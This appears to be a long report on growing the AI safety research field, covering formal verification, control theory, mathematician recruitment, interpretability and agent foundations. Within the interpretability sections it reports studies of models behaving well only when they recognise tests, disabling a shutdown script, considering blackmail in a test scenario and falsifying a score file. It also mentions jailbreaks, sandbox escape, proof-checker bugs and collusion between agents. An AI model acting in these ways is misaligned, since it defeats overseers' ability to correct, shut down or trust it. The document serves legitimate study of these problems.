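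The formula relies on one kernel, and kernels are unusually hard to divide into parts. CompCert, by contrast, has more than ten stages, which its author could prove separately. The essay's guess of a three- to tenfold speed-up over the next few years may also be too low, given how often AI progress surprised Dalrymple. Its practical advice is still reasonable: start with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, such as the database SQLite, and arrange for someone to adopt the result.

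Verified software has often failed to gain users. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified program for encrypting internet connections, but few people use it. Most applications rely on OpenSSL, an unverified alternative, and developers would have to rewrite those applications to switch to miTLS.

The verification tools also contain errors, including soundness bugs, which let a tool accept a proof of something false. The August post describes a search for such bugs in five popular tools, using an advanced AI model. The search found confirmed bugs in four of them, including Rocq. Human provers rarely stumble on these bugs, but an AI system that searches for any proof the checker will accept might exploit one, deliberately or not.

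### Proofs about neural networks

None of this makes it possible to prove that a large language model is honest. Nobody knows how to define honesty in terms of the billions of numbers inside a network, and a proof would have to cover every input the network could receive. Even for a network that controls a power grid, where engineers can define stability precisely, Ammann accepts that a direct proof may not be feasible. She hopes to use certificates instead, which are hard to find but much easier to check. A typical certificate is a quantity, rather like energy, that always falls as the system returns to a safe state.

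Proving things about the ordinary software around a network is much easier. One commenter on the August post points out that a sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted programs, has a simple specification: no program inside can write to any file outside. The proof needs no assumptions about the program, which could be a human hacker's code or an AI agent. The HACMS helicopter passed a very similar test.

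A verified sandbox has limits too. An agent might escape through a hardware fault that the proof doesn't cover. It can also do harm through permitted channels, without breaking any rule in the specification, if a company connects it to the internet or acts on its advice. Formal verification can therefore help to contain AI systems and protect other software from them, but it can't yet show what a model is trying to do. The August post concedes this and recommends the method only for the short-term problem of AI-assisted hacking.

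## Can AI safety borrow experts from control theory and mathematics?

Universities already support control theory and mathematics, and makers of aircraft, cars, robots and chemical plants hire control engineers. Recruiters for AI safety only have to persuade some of these people to change fields. The switch can take months, while training a new researcher takes years. But these experts bring their own ideas about which problems are worth working on, and most have a job to go back to.

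### Feedback, stability and safe sets

A car's cruise control uses feedback to hold a target speed, much as the controller in the earlier example kept the drone level. The system is stable if the speed settles back to the target after a hill or a gust of wind. Stability doesn't make the car safe, because the cruise control can hold a steady 20 metres per second while the car heads for a wall.

Control theorists deal with the wall by defining a *safe set*, the set of states that the system must not leave. It has to exclude some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. If the brakes can take off at most *a* metres per second every second, a car at speed *v* needs *v*²/2*a* metres to stop. The safe states are therefore those in which the distance *d* to the wall satisfies

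*d* ≥ *v*²/2*a*

With *v* = 20 and *a* = 5, the car needs 40 metres to stop. At 30 metres from the wall, it is undamaged but already outside the safe set, because no controller can stop it in time.

A *safety filter* lets the driver do anything while the car is well inside the safe set and brakes when the car is about to leave it. If the filter checks only twice a second, the car covers 10 metres between checks, so the filter has to brake once the distance falls below 50 metres.

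The filter works regardless of how the driver makes decisions, so the driver could be a neural network that nobody understands, which makes the idea attractive for AI safety. But the filter does need an accurate model of the brakes. On a wet road that halves *a*, the car needs 80 metres to stop, and a filter still set for 40 will let it hit the wall.

### Control theory applied to language models

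Researchers who treat a language model as a control problem usually take the text so far as the state and the prompt as the control input. In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Aman Bhargava and colleagues tested how far a short prompt can steer a model. For each of a set of Wikipedia passages, they chose a target token (a word or fragment of a word) and searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the target the model's most likely next token. They succeeded more than 97 per cent of the time when the target was the token that really came next, and at least 85 per cent of the time when it was any of the model's 75 most likely next tokens. Short prompts could even make some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

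These models had at most 40 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and steering one token is much easier than steering a long conversation. Still, the result is a safety concern because a system that responds so strongly to small inputs is as easy for an attacker to steer as it is for its operator.

In a later paper, *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), Ravi Pandya and colleagues, who work on robotics, point out that most guardrails for AI systems detect a harmful output and block it. For an agent that acts in the world, refusing to act may be dangerous, as it would be for a car approaching a wall. They trained a filter in simulation to predict which actions lead to situations that no later action can rescue, and to replace those actions with safer ones. In simulated driving and online commerce, the filter kept language-model agents away from collisions and bankruptcy without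 hurting their performance at the task. The same filter can be used with different models. However, a simulator allows unlimited practice at failing, which is hard to get elsewhere.

### What fails without equations of motion

The car's filter relied on an equation of motion, a formula that gives the next state from the current state and the driver's action. A language model has such a formula in a narrow sense, because its weights determine how likely each next token is. But the formula has billions of terms, and it covers only the model, so it can't predict what a user will type or what a website will return when an agent presses a button.

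Researchers can fit an approximate equation to recorded behaviour, but this gives them statistical evidence instead of a proof. If a learned filter completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, its failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, provided later runs resemble the tests. Agents that carry out a million runs a day could still fail up to about 3,000 times a day.

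Other assumptions from control theory also fail for language models. Unlike the distance to a wall, which is easy to measure, harm in a conversation has no agreed measure, so a filter has to rely on a classifier that may be wrong. Control theorists also usually assume that disturbances such as wind have a known maximum strength and aren't designed to cause a crash, but people who attack language models choose inputs to make them fail.

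The system may also change after the engineer designs the controller. *Math for AI safety*, the invitation to mathematicians mentioned earlier, gives the example of a thermostat whose heater has been replaced with an air conditioner. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and the room gets colder. The paper contrasts this with an agent that keeps succeeding however someone rewires its surroundings. Such an agent must in some sense track what causes what, and Richens and Everitt have proved a theorem to this effect. Under certain conditions, an outsider can work out the agent's causal model by watching its choices.

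For example, suppose an agent has to choose between two treatments for a disease that has two types. The first treatment always cures type A and never cures type B, while the second has the same fixed chance of curing either. An experimenter varies the share of patients with type A and tells the agent the share. If the agent switches to the first treatment when the share passes 30 per cent, it must estimate the second treatment's chance of success at 30 per cent.

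In a follow-up with Abel, they extended this to agents that can pursue long chains of goals. An outsider can use such an agent's choices to recover the probability that one state of the environment leads to another, which is what an equation of motion provides. The bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for chains of *n* goals, so halving it requires chains four times as long. This is promising for control theorists but far from a usable controller. The first theorem assumes that the outsider knows the agent's goals, and its method needs unlimited exact answers from the agent.

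The number of control theorists working on AI safety is unknown but probably small. They have less of an entry point than mathematicians do. *Math for AI safety* has sections for logicians, probabilists, algebraists and analysts, but none for control theorists. Many of them might be more useful staying in their own field and designing limits for the power grids, vehicles and factories that AI systems will operate. Such grids, vehicles and factories have equations of motion, and the gatekeeper that Dalrymple proposed would have depended on experts who can write those equations down.

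### Two problems for a newcomer

The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* brought researchers together for six weeks in late 2025 because, its organisers wrote, many mathematicians wanted to contribute to AI safety but had no clear way to do so. One of its main aims was to find guiding questions.

Lionel Levine wrote *Math for AI safety* to supply such questions, and one of them comes from a video game. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin at the right end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. "Go right" and "go to the coin" had earned the same score during training, so testing the agent on the same levels could not have shown which one it had learned.

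Levine reduces the game to a single line and moves the coin from its usual place in a fraction *ε* of the training episodes. The problem is to find the probability that a small trained network will go right when the coin is on the left. This probability may depend on *ε*, the width of the network and how the network receives its input.

For the simplest learners, which only add up weighted inputs, the answer is known, and it is surprising. Suppose the learner receives two numbers, the coin's position relative to the player (positive if the coin is to the right) and a constant *c*. In training the coin is always at least one step to the right, and sometimes exactly one. With enough training by the standard method, the learner approaches the rule

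go right if *position* + *c*² > 0

If *c* is 1, the player turns back for any coin more than one step to its left. If *c* is 10, it ignores every coin less than 100 steps to its left. The game and the training episodes are the same in both cases, so an arbitrary choice of scale decides which goal the learner picks up. Nobody knows the answer for networks with as few as two hidden units, even when *ε* is zero. A newcomer could simulate thousands of these tiny networks in an afternoon, guess the pattern and try to prove it.

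Levine's other accessible problem concerns programs that can read each other's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots seem likely to get stuck, because each must first prove that the other will cooperate.

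They don't get stuck, because of a theorem Löb proved in the 1950s. If a formal system can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. Let *P* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If *P* had a proof, each program would eventually find it and cooperate, which would make *P* true. The system can check this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove *P*, and both programs cooperate.

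This version of FairBot can search for proofs forever, but a real program has to stop at some maximum proof length. The open problem is how long that maximum must be for two copies to cooperate. The idea might work in practice if the maximum grows with, say, the square of the programs' length and there is a clever way to search, but it won't work if the maximum doubles with every extra symbol. Levine suggests starting with two specific programs in a weak logical system and tabulating the shortest limit at which they cooperate.

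The coin problem is a better investment for safety than the FairBot problem. A good answer would tell developers how much variety to put into training to avoid a particular kind of mistake. The FairBot problem assumes that one agent can prove things about another by reading it, and nobody can yet do that with a large neural network. Levine acknowledges that progress on it could also do harm, because agents that can cooperate so reliably could collude against the people they work for.

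### Whether these are the right problems

AI systems supplied many of the problems in the larger collection that accompanies the paper. Levine says one model wrote about 200 pages of them overnight, and a second model then checked whether each was open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety. The check found a gap in the published proof behind the FairBot problem, and the mathematician Andrew Critch corrected his theorem in July 2026. But relevance to safety is much harder to check than a proof, and a mathematician new to the subject would struggle to notice when the model has misjudged it.

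Several participants in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an online discussion from September 2026, question the whole approach. One thinks that many alignment problems are either ill-defined or too hard, and a working mathematician agrees. Another doubts that anyone can point newcomers to the parts of the problem that matter, because those parts require years of work on vague questions. A third asks whether turning alignment into neat mathematical puzzles has ever recruited anyone or produced useful work. Levine's collection is too new to provide evidence either way.

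The mathematician who started the discussion has the more modest aim of persuading senior colleagues to hear the argument about catastrophic risk before they leave for AI companies. Some are leaving without having thought about the risk for five minutes, and getting them to listen seems easier than turning them into alignment researchers. AI safety is therefore competing with much richer employers for the experts it wants to borrow.

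### The Mathematical AI Safety Institute

In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, and announced that he was leaving to work on safety at OpenAI, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. He had become convinced that AI would soon outdo professional mathematicians at their current work. He told Understanding AI, in *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, that he was using his sudden publicity to direct people into AI safety.

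Less than seven weeks later he launched the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) in the San Francisco Bay Area and became its scientific director. Accounts differ on what happened in between. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that he took leave from Toronto to work at OpenAI, while *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* (Jackson) says that he founded the institute instead of going there. His co-founder is Critch, whose theorem Levine's second problem builds on.

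MAISI wants methods for quantifying and reducing the risks of AI. Tsimerman is especially interested in working out what a network has learned and how it makes decisions. According to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, the institute will run like a mathematics department, with seminars, working groups and guest lectures. It will publish in lecture notes and blogs when peer review would be too slow.

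MAISI aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027, when its first full research semester begins, and 30 to 100 by September. Hemmadi says the first group will be up to 30 mathematics faculty members, who will spend a semester learning from and working with AI engineers. In an interview published after the launch, Jackson says MAISI is hiring dozens of theorists and still looking for more funders.

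Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, provided MAISI's first $10 million. If each person costs $200,000 a year, that pays for 30 people for 20 months or 100 people for six months. The upper target for September 2027 therefore depends on money MAISI had not yet raised.

The main attraction of this plan is speed. Thirty professors could be working on AI safety within four months of the announcement, and the field's worst shortage is of people who can lead research. It is doubtful, though, that one semester would prepare them to lead research in AI safety. Tsimerman promises to teach them existing theories quickly, and that job will fall to the few people who already know those theories well.

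### Paying academics where they are

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project instead pays researchers in other disciplines to work on alignment without having to change employer. The fund opened in July 2025. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* says that progress will need fields such as cognitive science, learning theory and information theory.

In February 2026 the UK government announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. Its *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the fund at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Grants can reach £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute, and the average is about £450,000. Researchers also get computing power and mentoring from the institute's scientists, Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports.

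*UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. About one in thirteen succeeded. The winners' fields include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Some of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applications were no doubt weak, or old projects with a new label, but the number of applications suggests that a lack of money limits conversion more than a lack of willing academics does. The institute planned to open a second round in summer 2026.

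If we guess that each researcher costs £100,000 a year, including overheads, an average grant funds two people for a little over two years. That is long enough to finish a project but too short to fund a student through an American-style doctorate.

### Borrowing from consulting firms

Some of the work doesn't need a professor. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked for machine-learning researchers in consulting firms, which already hire out their staff by the hour. They screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that appeared to offer machine-learning consulting. Together, these 403 have about 3.3 million employees.

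To estimate how many of these people could do technical research, two human reviewers rated 585 CVs from LinkedIn. Their ratings were used to test keyword searches and language models that could screen the rest. The central estimate was 1,121 people, with an 80 per cent interval from 252 to 3,165. About four-fifths of them worked at 81 firms, and the method found nobody suitable at 126 others.

The interval is wide because the screening produces many false positives. The best method correctly rejected 92.6 per cent of unsuitable CVs, but wrongly accepting the other 7.4 per cent of 3.3 million people would add about 240,000, far more than a few hundred real researchers. Schons and colleagues corrected for this by assuming how rare such researchers are in consulting, and the result depends heavily on those assumptions. When they applied their method to Anthropic, which had 2,000 employees,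 it found nine machine-learning researchers, a result they attribute to missing data and to assumptions made for consultancies. The search was also only in English and relied on people having LinkedIn profiles.

The study also included a three-day practical test. Of 97 companies approached, 20 applied and eight took part. They had to extend a method for making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge so that the method removed the knowledge in stages. Three companies scored above 90 per cent and earned a recommendation, two earned a conditional recommendation and three failed. AI agents scored 30 to 40 per cent on the same task, but they used models from the summer of 2025, so the comparison is probably out of date.

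This shows that some firms can do the work. It can't confirm the estimate of 1,121, because more than half of the companies approached were not among the 403, and the eight that took part had volunteered. Prices ranged from nothing to $350 an hour. At the top rate, a full-time consultant would cost roughly $600,000 a year.

In the trials, even the best firms preferred an outsider, such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the goals and direct the research. Consultants can therefore multiply the output of experienced safety researchers, but they also add to the demands on those researchers. A funder without research leaders would gain little from hiring consultants.

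### Getting useful work from borrowed experts

Professors are used to choosing their own problems, which makes them both more valuable and riskier than consultants. Someone who has spent twenty years on the symmetries of equations will naturally look for symmetries in neural networks. This sometimes works, as when researchers used Fourier analysis, which was not developed for AI, to explain how a network did clock arithmetic. But it can also produce elegant theorems about networks too simple to deploy.

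A funder could reduce the risk by asking, before funding a question, who would use the answer and what they would do differently. The coin problem easily passes this test, but the FairBot problem doesn't yet. It would also help to pair each newcomer with a safety researcher who can tell them when a question doesn't matter, though the supervision limit applies to these researchers as much as to doctoral supervisors. Some money should still go to questions that fail the test, because funders may be wrong about what matters.

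Keeping these experts in the field after their grant ends is the harder problem. PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* offered a six-week course on mathematical approaches to alignment, and its organisers hoped that participants would then find philanthropic funding to continue. An academic who can't find any will go back to the work that earns promotion at their home institution.

Professors who go home after visiting MAISI can still benefit AI safety. If ten of its first 30 visitors returned to their departments and each took on two doctoral students in AI safety, the field would gain 20 researchers in five or six years, while universities kept paying the professors. If all 30 moved to an AI company, their departments would lose 30 supervisors. To support the 20 students, somebody would have to guarantee their funding for the whole doctorate before the professors left California. At an assumed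 $80,000 a year for each student, this would cost about $9 million over five and a half years, nearly as much as MAISI's entire initial grant.

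## What happens when interpretability or agent foundations falls out of favour within AI safety?

AI companies and AI safety's own funders pay for much of the work in interpretability and agent foundations. Researchers in these fields therefore have fewer alternatives than a mathematician, who can return to a mathematics department when an AI safety grant runs out. If a few research leaders change their minds, much of either field can change direction with them.

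In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its main method and later its main aim, but its researchers stayed together and found other work to do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest supporter of agent foundations, had parted with its research team in 2024, and those researchers dispersed.

### A crowded field and its favourite tool

Interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team. By 2025 it had also spread well beyond the AI companies. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, non-profits such as EleutherAI, and universities including Harvard and MIT.

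Many of these people worked on the same tool, the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). It addresses the problem that networks seem to store more concepts than they have numbers to store them in. Suppose a layer has two numbers but needs to represent three topics. It can give each topic a direction, like clock hands pointing at 12, 4 and 8. Neither number means much on its own, but the direction identifies the topic as long as only one comes up at a time.

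An SAE is a second network that tries to recover such directions from recordings of the first network's activity, without anyone telling it what the topics are. It approximates the activity *x* as a sum

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

where each *d* is a learned direction and each *f* is the strength of that direction at the moment. There are far more directions than numbers in *x*, so something has to stop the SAE from using all of them at once. In DeepMind's standard version, training minimises

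reconstruction error + *λ* × (number of directions in use)

and a larger *λ* gives fewer active directions but a less accurate copy. One of the team's SAEs had about 131,000 directions for a single layer. Researchers call these directions features, and hoped that each would match a concept people recognise.

Nobody knows which concepts a language model really uses, so researchers could not check whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) had found the right ones. Instead, they measured how accurately it reconstructed the model's activations with a given number of active features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that this measure can mislead. On artificial data whose true features were known, three of the four leading designs captured about 71 per cent of the variation but found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features.

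### The test that SAEs failed

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team tried using SAEs to detect harmful intent in prompts, a task that matters to people outside interpretability. They also wanted to catch prompts disguised by a jailbreak, a wording designed to get round a model's refusals.

The detectors were trained on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts used one of four jailbreaks, and some harmless ones included dangerous-looking text but only asked for something like a count of its words. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks and new harmless requests, such as repeating the text in capitals.

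The team compared the SAEs with a *linear probe*, one of the simplest classifiers, which multiplies each number in a layer by a learned weight and adds up the results. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. On Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, the probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones.

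A classifier built on a few SAE features did worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, although the team had expected it to do better because it would have fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. A single feature couldn't even fit the training examples. About 20 features could, but they fell behind the probe on the new datasets and jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

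The team also ran a probe on the SAE's copy of the activity instead of the original. The probe's score was about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that the copy lacked some of the relevant information.

SAEs did help the team clean its data. The team noticed a feature that seemed to respond to question marks, and found that only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a classifier could have done well by detecting questions. Fixing this also improved the probe's data, so the comparison slightly understates the value of SAEs.

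Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment couldn't show much about SAEs in particular. Even a perfect SAE might lose to a probe, because a rule that uses only a few concepts won't necessarily generalise better. He thought a win for a method that involves no interpretability should lower people's opinion of interpretability as a whole. The DeepMind side replied that the team hadn't relied on this one result. SAEs had also disappointed at other tasks, such as making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and their few successes seemed contrived.

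Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, though two of them also worked on the DeepMind study. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they say promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline. They add that they had wanted SAEs to win, which makes their finding more convincing.

### The pragmatic turn

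Google DeepMind's interpretability team first moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders, and later dropped the larger aim of fully reverse-engineering networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the new approach, in which researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. They can spend about two weeks on open-ended exploration before looking for such a task. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that powerful AI arrives in two to five years.

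Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activity associated with recognising a test, subtracted it, and saw misaligned behaviour in roughly 8 per cent of cases. They got the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

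In another case, DeepMind's researchers wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. They used no interpretability tools and just read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing its assigned problems took priority over shutting down. When they made the priority clear in the prompt, the model always complied.

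Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the older aim of full understanding in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares full understanding to using a proper debugger instead of printing a few values and guessing. He expects knowledge of why a safety method works to outlast the method itself, since future AI may look very different from today's.

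Gao also points to progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which together had over 1,500 channels. His team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, these circuits come from small models that the team trained from scratch to be simple inside, and nobody has shown that the approach works on an existing large model. Gao admits that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests he can think of.

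One commenter on his essay thinks that fully understanding a model is impossible, because the model absorbs far more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. The commenter adds that the goal of partial understanding is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic goal. Another commenter fears that pragmatic tools will become less effective over time. If developers select models that show no warning signs on a tool, they may get models whose warning signs the tool can't detect. Deeper understanding might remain useful for longer under this kind of selection.

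A 2026 critique, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that if researchers judge every project against simple baselines, the projects that survive will be those that beat the baselines, whether or not they explain anything. The worry is reasonable, but the SAE results show the risk of working without such comparisons, since DeepMind's team says it learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could do what it hoped.

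The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Google DeepMind calls reverse-engineering one bet among several and doesn't want everyone to stop. Its advice is for the next researcher deciding what to work on. But that advice is sound only while enough other people keep working on reverse-engineering, and nobody is responsible for tracking how many do. For now, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Goodfire all have people working on it. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* argues that people can build advanced AI they understand.

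### When written reasoning becomes harder to check

The Gemini case was easy because the model's written reasoning was informative. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced model, had become less monitorable, so reading it reveals less about what the model is doing. OpenAI stressed other auditing techniques. Some of these need no access to a model's internals, so the change doesn't necessarily create jobs for interpretability researchers. But it makes reading a model's reasoning, the easiest alternative to their work, less useful, less than a year after DeepMind recommended trying that method first.

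Anthropic had kept a large interpretability team, and two months earlier the team had published a method that doesn't depend on written reasoning. The method, called the Jacobian lens, translates activity in the middle of a model into a list of words (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

Let *h* be the activity at some middle layer. The researchers calculate how a small change in *h* would alter the activity at the model's last layer, both at that point in the text and later on. They average this over many positions in 1,000 prompts, which gives a matrix *J*. To read a particular *h*, they compute

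word scores = *W* × norm(*Jh*)

where norm is a rescaling step and *W* is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final activity into scores for the next word. The highest-scoring words are those that this activity would, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point. The averaging removes the peculiarities of any one prompt.

Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it partway through the calculation. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the answer changed to 6, so Claude was using the pattern to work out its answer.

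Anthropic's paper summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares these patterns to a neuroscience theory in which the brain broadcasts a small amount of information to many specialised systems. The patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, Claude still wrote fluently, but its multi-step reasoning almost completely failed.

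The lens has already been useful in safety audits. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant, found out that an executive planned to shut it down, and had the chance to blackmail him over an affair. It never did, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to recognising a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. In another audit, Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a score file, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false numbers.

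These results warrant some caution. Suppressing "fictional" might change more than the model's recognition of a test, and DeepMind's team raises a similar doubt about the earlier experiment on Sonnet 4.5. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token in the model's vocabulary, and its developers call it imperfect. The research is also Anthropic's account of its own models, although the company released the code and invited comments from outside experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain theory.

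Still, the paper is good evidence for keeping a team together. The lens refines an older and simpler technique, and finding out what it could do took researchers who had experience intervening in a model's internals and access to an advanced model. Liang's (2026) slides summarising the paper list 16 authors, all at Anthropic, including Subhash Kantamneni, who was first author on the sceptical study of SAEs. A company that began hiring an interpretability team in September 2026 could copy the published code at once, but the team would need time to gain that experience.

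### How agent foundations lost its main employer

Agent foundations has never had hundreds of researchers. For most of its history, the field was centred on MIRI, a small non-profit in Berkeley that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. The FairBot problem, about programs that cooperate by reading each other's code, grew out of work there.

MIRI's best-known result, from 2016, is a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Ordinary probability theory offers little help because it assumes a reasoner who already knows all the consequences of its beliefs. The paper, *Logical Induction*, treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market. A reasoner passes the paper's test if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can win unlimited amounts from it while risking only a limited amount. The paper also gives an algorithm that passes,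 though it is far too slow to use.

In January 2024 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that MIRI would now prioritise policy and public communication over research. MIRI's leaders thought that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and they wanted governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. By the middle of the year the agent foundations team had left. MIRI started a technical governance team, which produced the treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues discussed earlier.

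The researchers went in different directions. Abram Demski continued his research independently and looked for collaborators through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes work on human genetic engineering, and now spends much less time on AI safety. Vanessa Kosoy, whose work MIRI had supported for years, leads a small group called CORAL, which uses machine learning theory to study agents. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *Logical Induction* and had left MIRI years before, co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute in 2026.

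Other small groups continue the work. John Wentworth and David Lorell study when two different minds will form the same concepts, and Alex Altair runs a group called Dovetail. Researchers meet at conferences organised by Iliad, a non-profit for mathematical approaches to alignment. It planned a five-day meeting on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2025 for about 35 people, which gives some idea of the field's size. Much of the funding has come from the Long-Term Future Fund, which often supports individuals for a year or less, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

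The field may be safer spread across several groups than under one employer, since no single decision can now end it. But a researcher on a one-year grant can't promise a student four years of supervision.

### One funder's list

A large funder can affect a field this small just by stating its preferences. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months, with more available if the proposals were good enough. The funder, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving later that year, listed 21 research areas. It marked eight as favourites and warned that proposals in three others would face a high bar. It advised applicants with more than one idea to avoid those three.

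Interpretability was well represented in the call, with seven of the 21 areas concerned with making models more transparent. One of these, using knowledge of a model's internals for practical tasks, was starred. The funder also asked for ways of finding features that went beyond SAEs shortly before DeepMind published its negative results, so it was already encouraging alternatives to the popular approach.

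In its detailed guide, Open Philanthropy (2025) put research on the nature of agency at the end of an area marked with a dagger, "conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI". It says such work might help people understand the risks, but that the topic has been more intellectually appealing than tractable, with progress extremely difficult and remote from real AI systems. It also says it may lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from others. Applicants needed a strong record of progress on philosophically difficult problems, and the funder preferred projects with some connection to experiments.

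The first reason is fair. After more than a decade of work, agent foundations had given AI developers very little they could use, and the money could be put to good use elsewhere. The second reason is more worrying for a shrinking field because it can reinforce itself. When fewer people work on a subject, a funder has fewer experts to consult, so it becomes more cautious and even fewer people enter. The same funder had overcome this problem in 2017, when it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outside machine-learning researcher had reviewed *Logical Induction* very favourably.

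Requiring a strong record makes sense when judging individual proposals. But it meant the call could support established researchers while offering little to newcomers, so someone else would have to train the next group of researchers.

Open Philanthropy says it favours areas its evaluators know and doesn't claim that its list ranks what matters most. Applicants may still choose the starred areas because they need the money. Open Philanthropy also set a high bar for work on designing models that are easier to understand, for the same two reasons, but Gao's team at OpenAI was soon reporting progress on something very similar. OpenAI could judge and pay for the work itself, so it didn't need Open Philanthropy's approval, whereas agent foundations has no such employer.

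The funder set a high bar for grants but did not rule them out, and its interests have changed since. Its 2026 grant to the Mathematical AI Safety Institute supports much more than agent foundations, but the institute's co-founder, Critch, gained some of his expertise at MIRI.

### Correction or loss of capacity?

DeepMind's retreat from SAEs looks like a correction. The team said beforehand what SAEs should be able to do, compared them fairly with a simpler method, and published the disappointing result. Its members then found much of what they had learned useful elsewhere. Google DeepMind lists among these lessons skill at working with a model's internals, experience of investigating odd behaviour in depth, and the habit of testing several explanations when nobody knows the right answer.

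Some of the old capacity also remains. In December 2025, weeks after explaining its change of direction, the company released Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of trained SAEs and related tools. If somebody solves the problems with SAEs, other researchers can start from this collection. The practice of fully reverse-engineering a network is more at risk, because pragmatic projects don't require it.

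MIRI ended its agent foundations programme because its leaders expected the research to take longer than the world had left, not because any experiment had shown it to be a dead end. If they were right about the time, the decision was sensible however good the research was. But the halt MIRI now wants by treaty would need alignment researchers for as long as it lasted, so if MIRI got the treaty, there would be demand for the kind of slow, theoretical work it stopped supporting.

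The general skills of agent foundations, such as logic, probability and learning theory, transfer easily, and mathematics departments will keep teaching them. Knowledge of which definitions of an agent people have tried, and why each one failed, is much harder to replace. The written record is especially incomplete because from 2018 MIRI kept most of its new results private by default. Without researchers such as Demski or Kosoy to explain the known problems, even a newcomer who is excellent at mathematics could spend a year rediscovering one of them.

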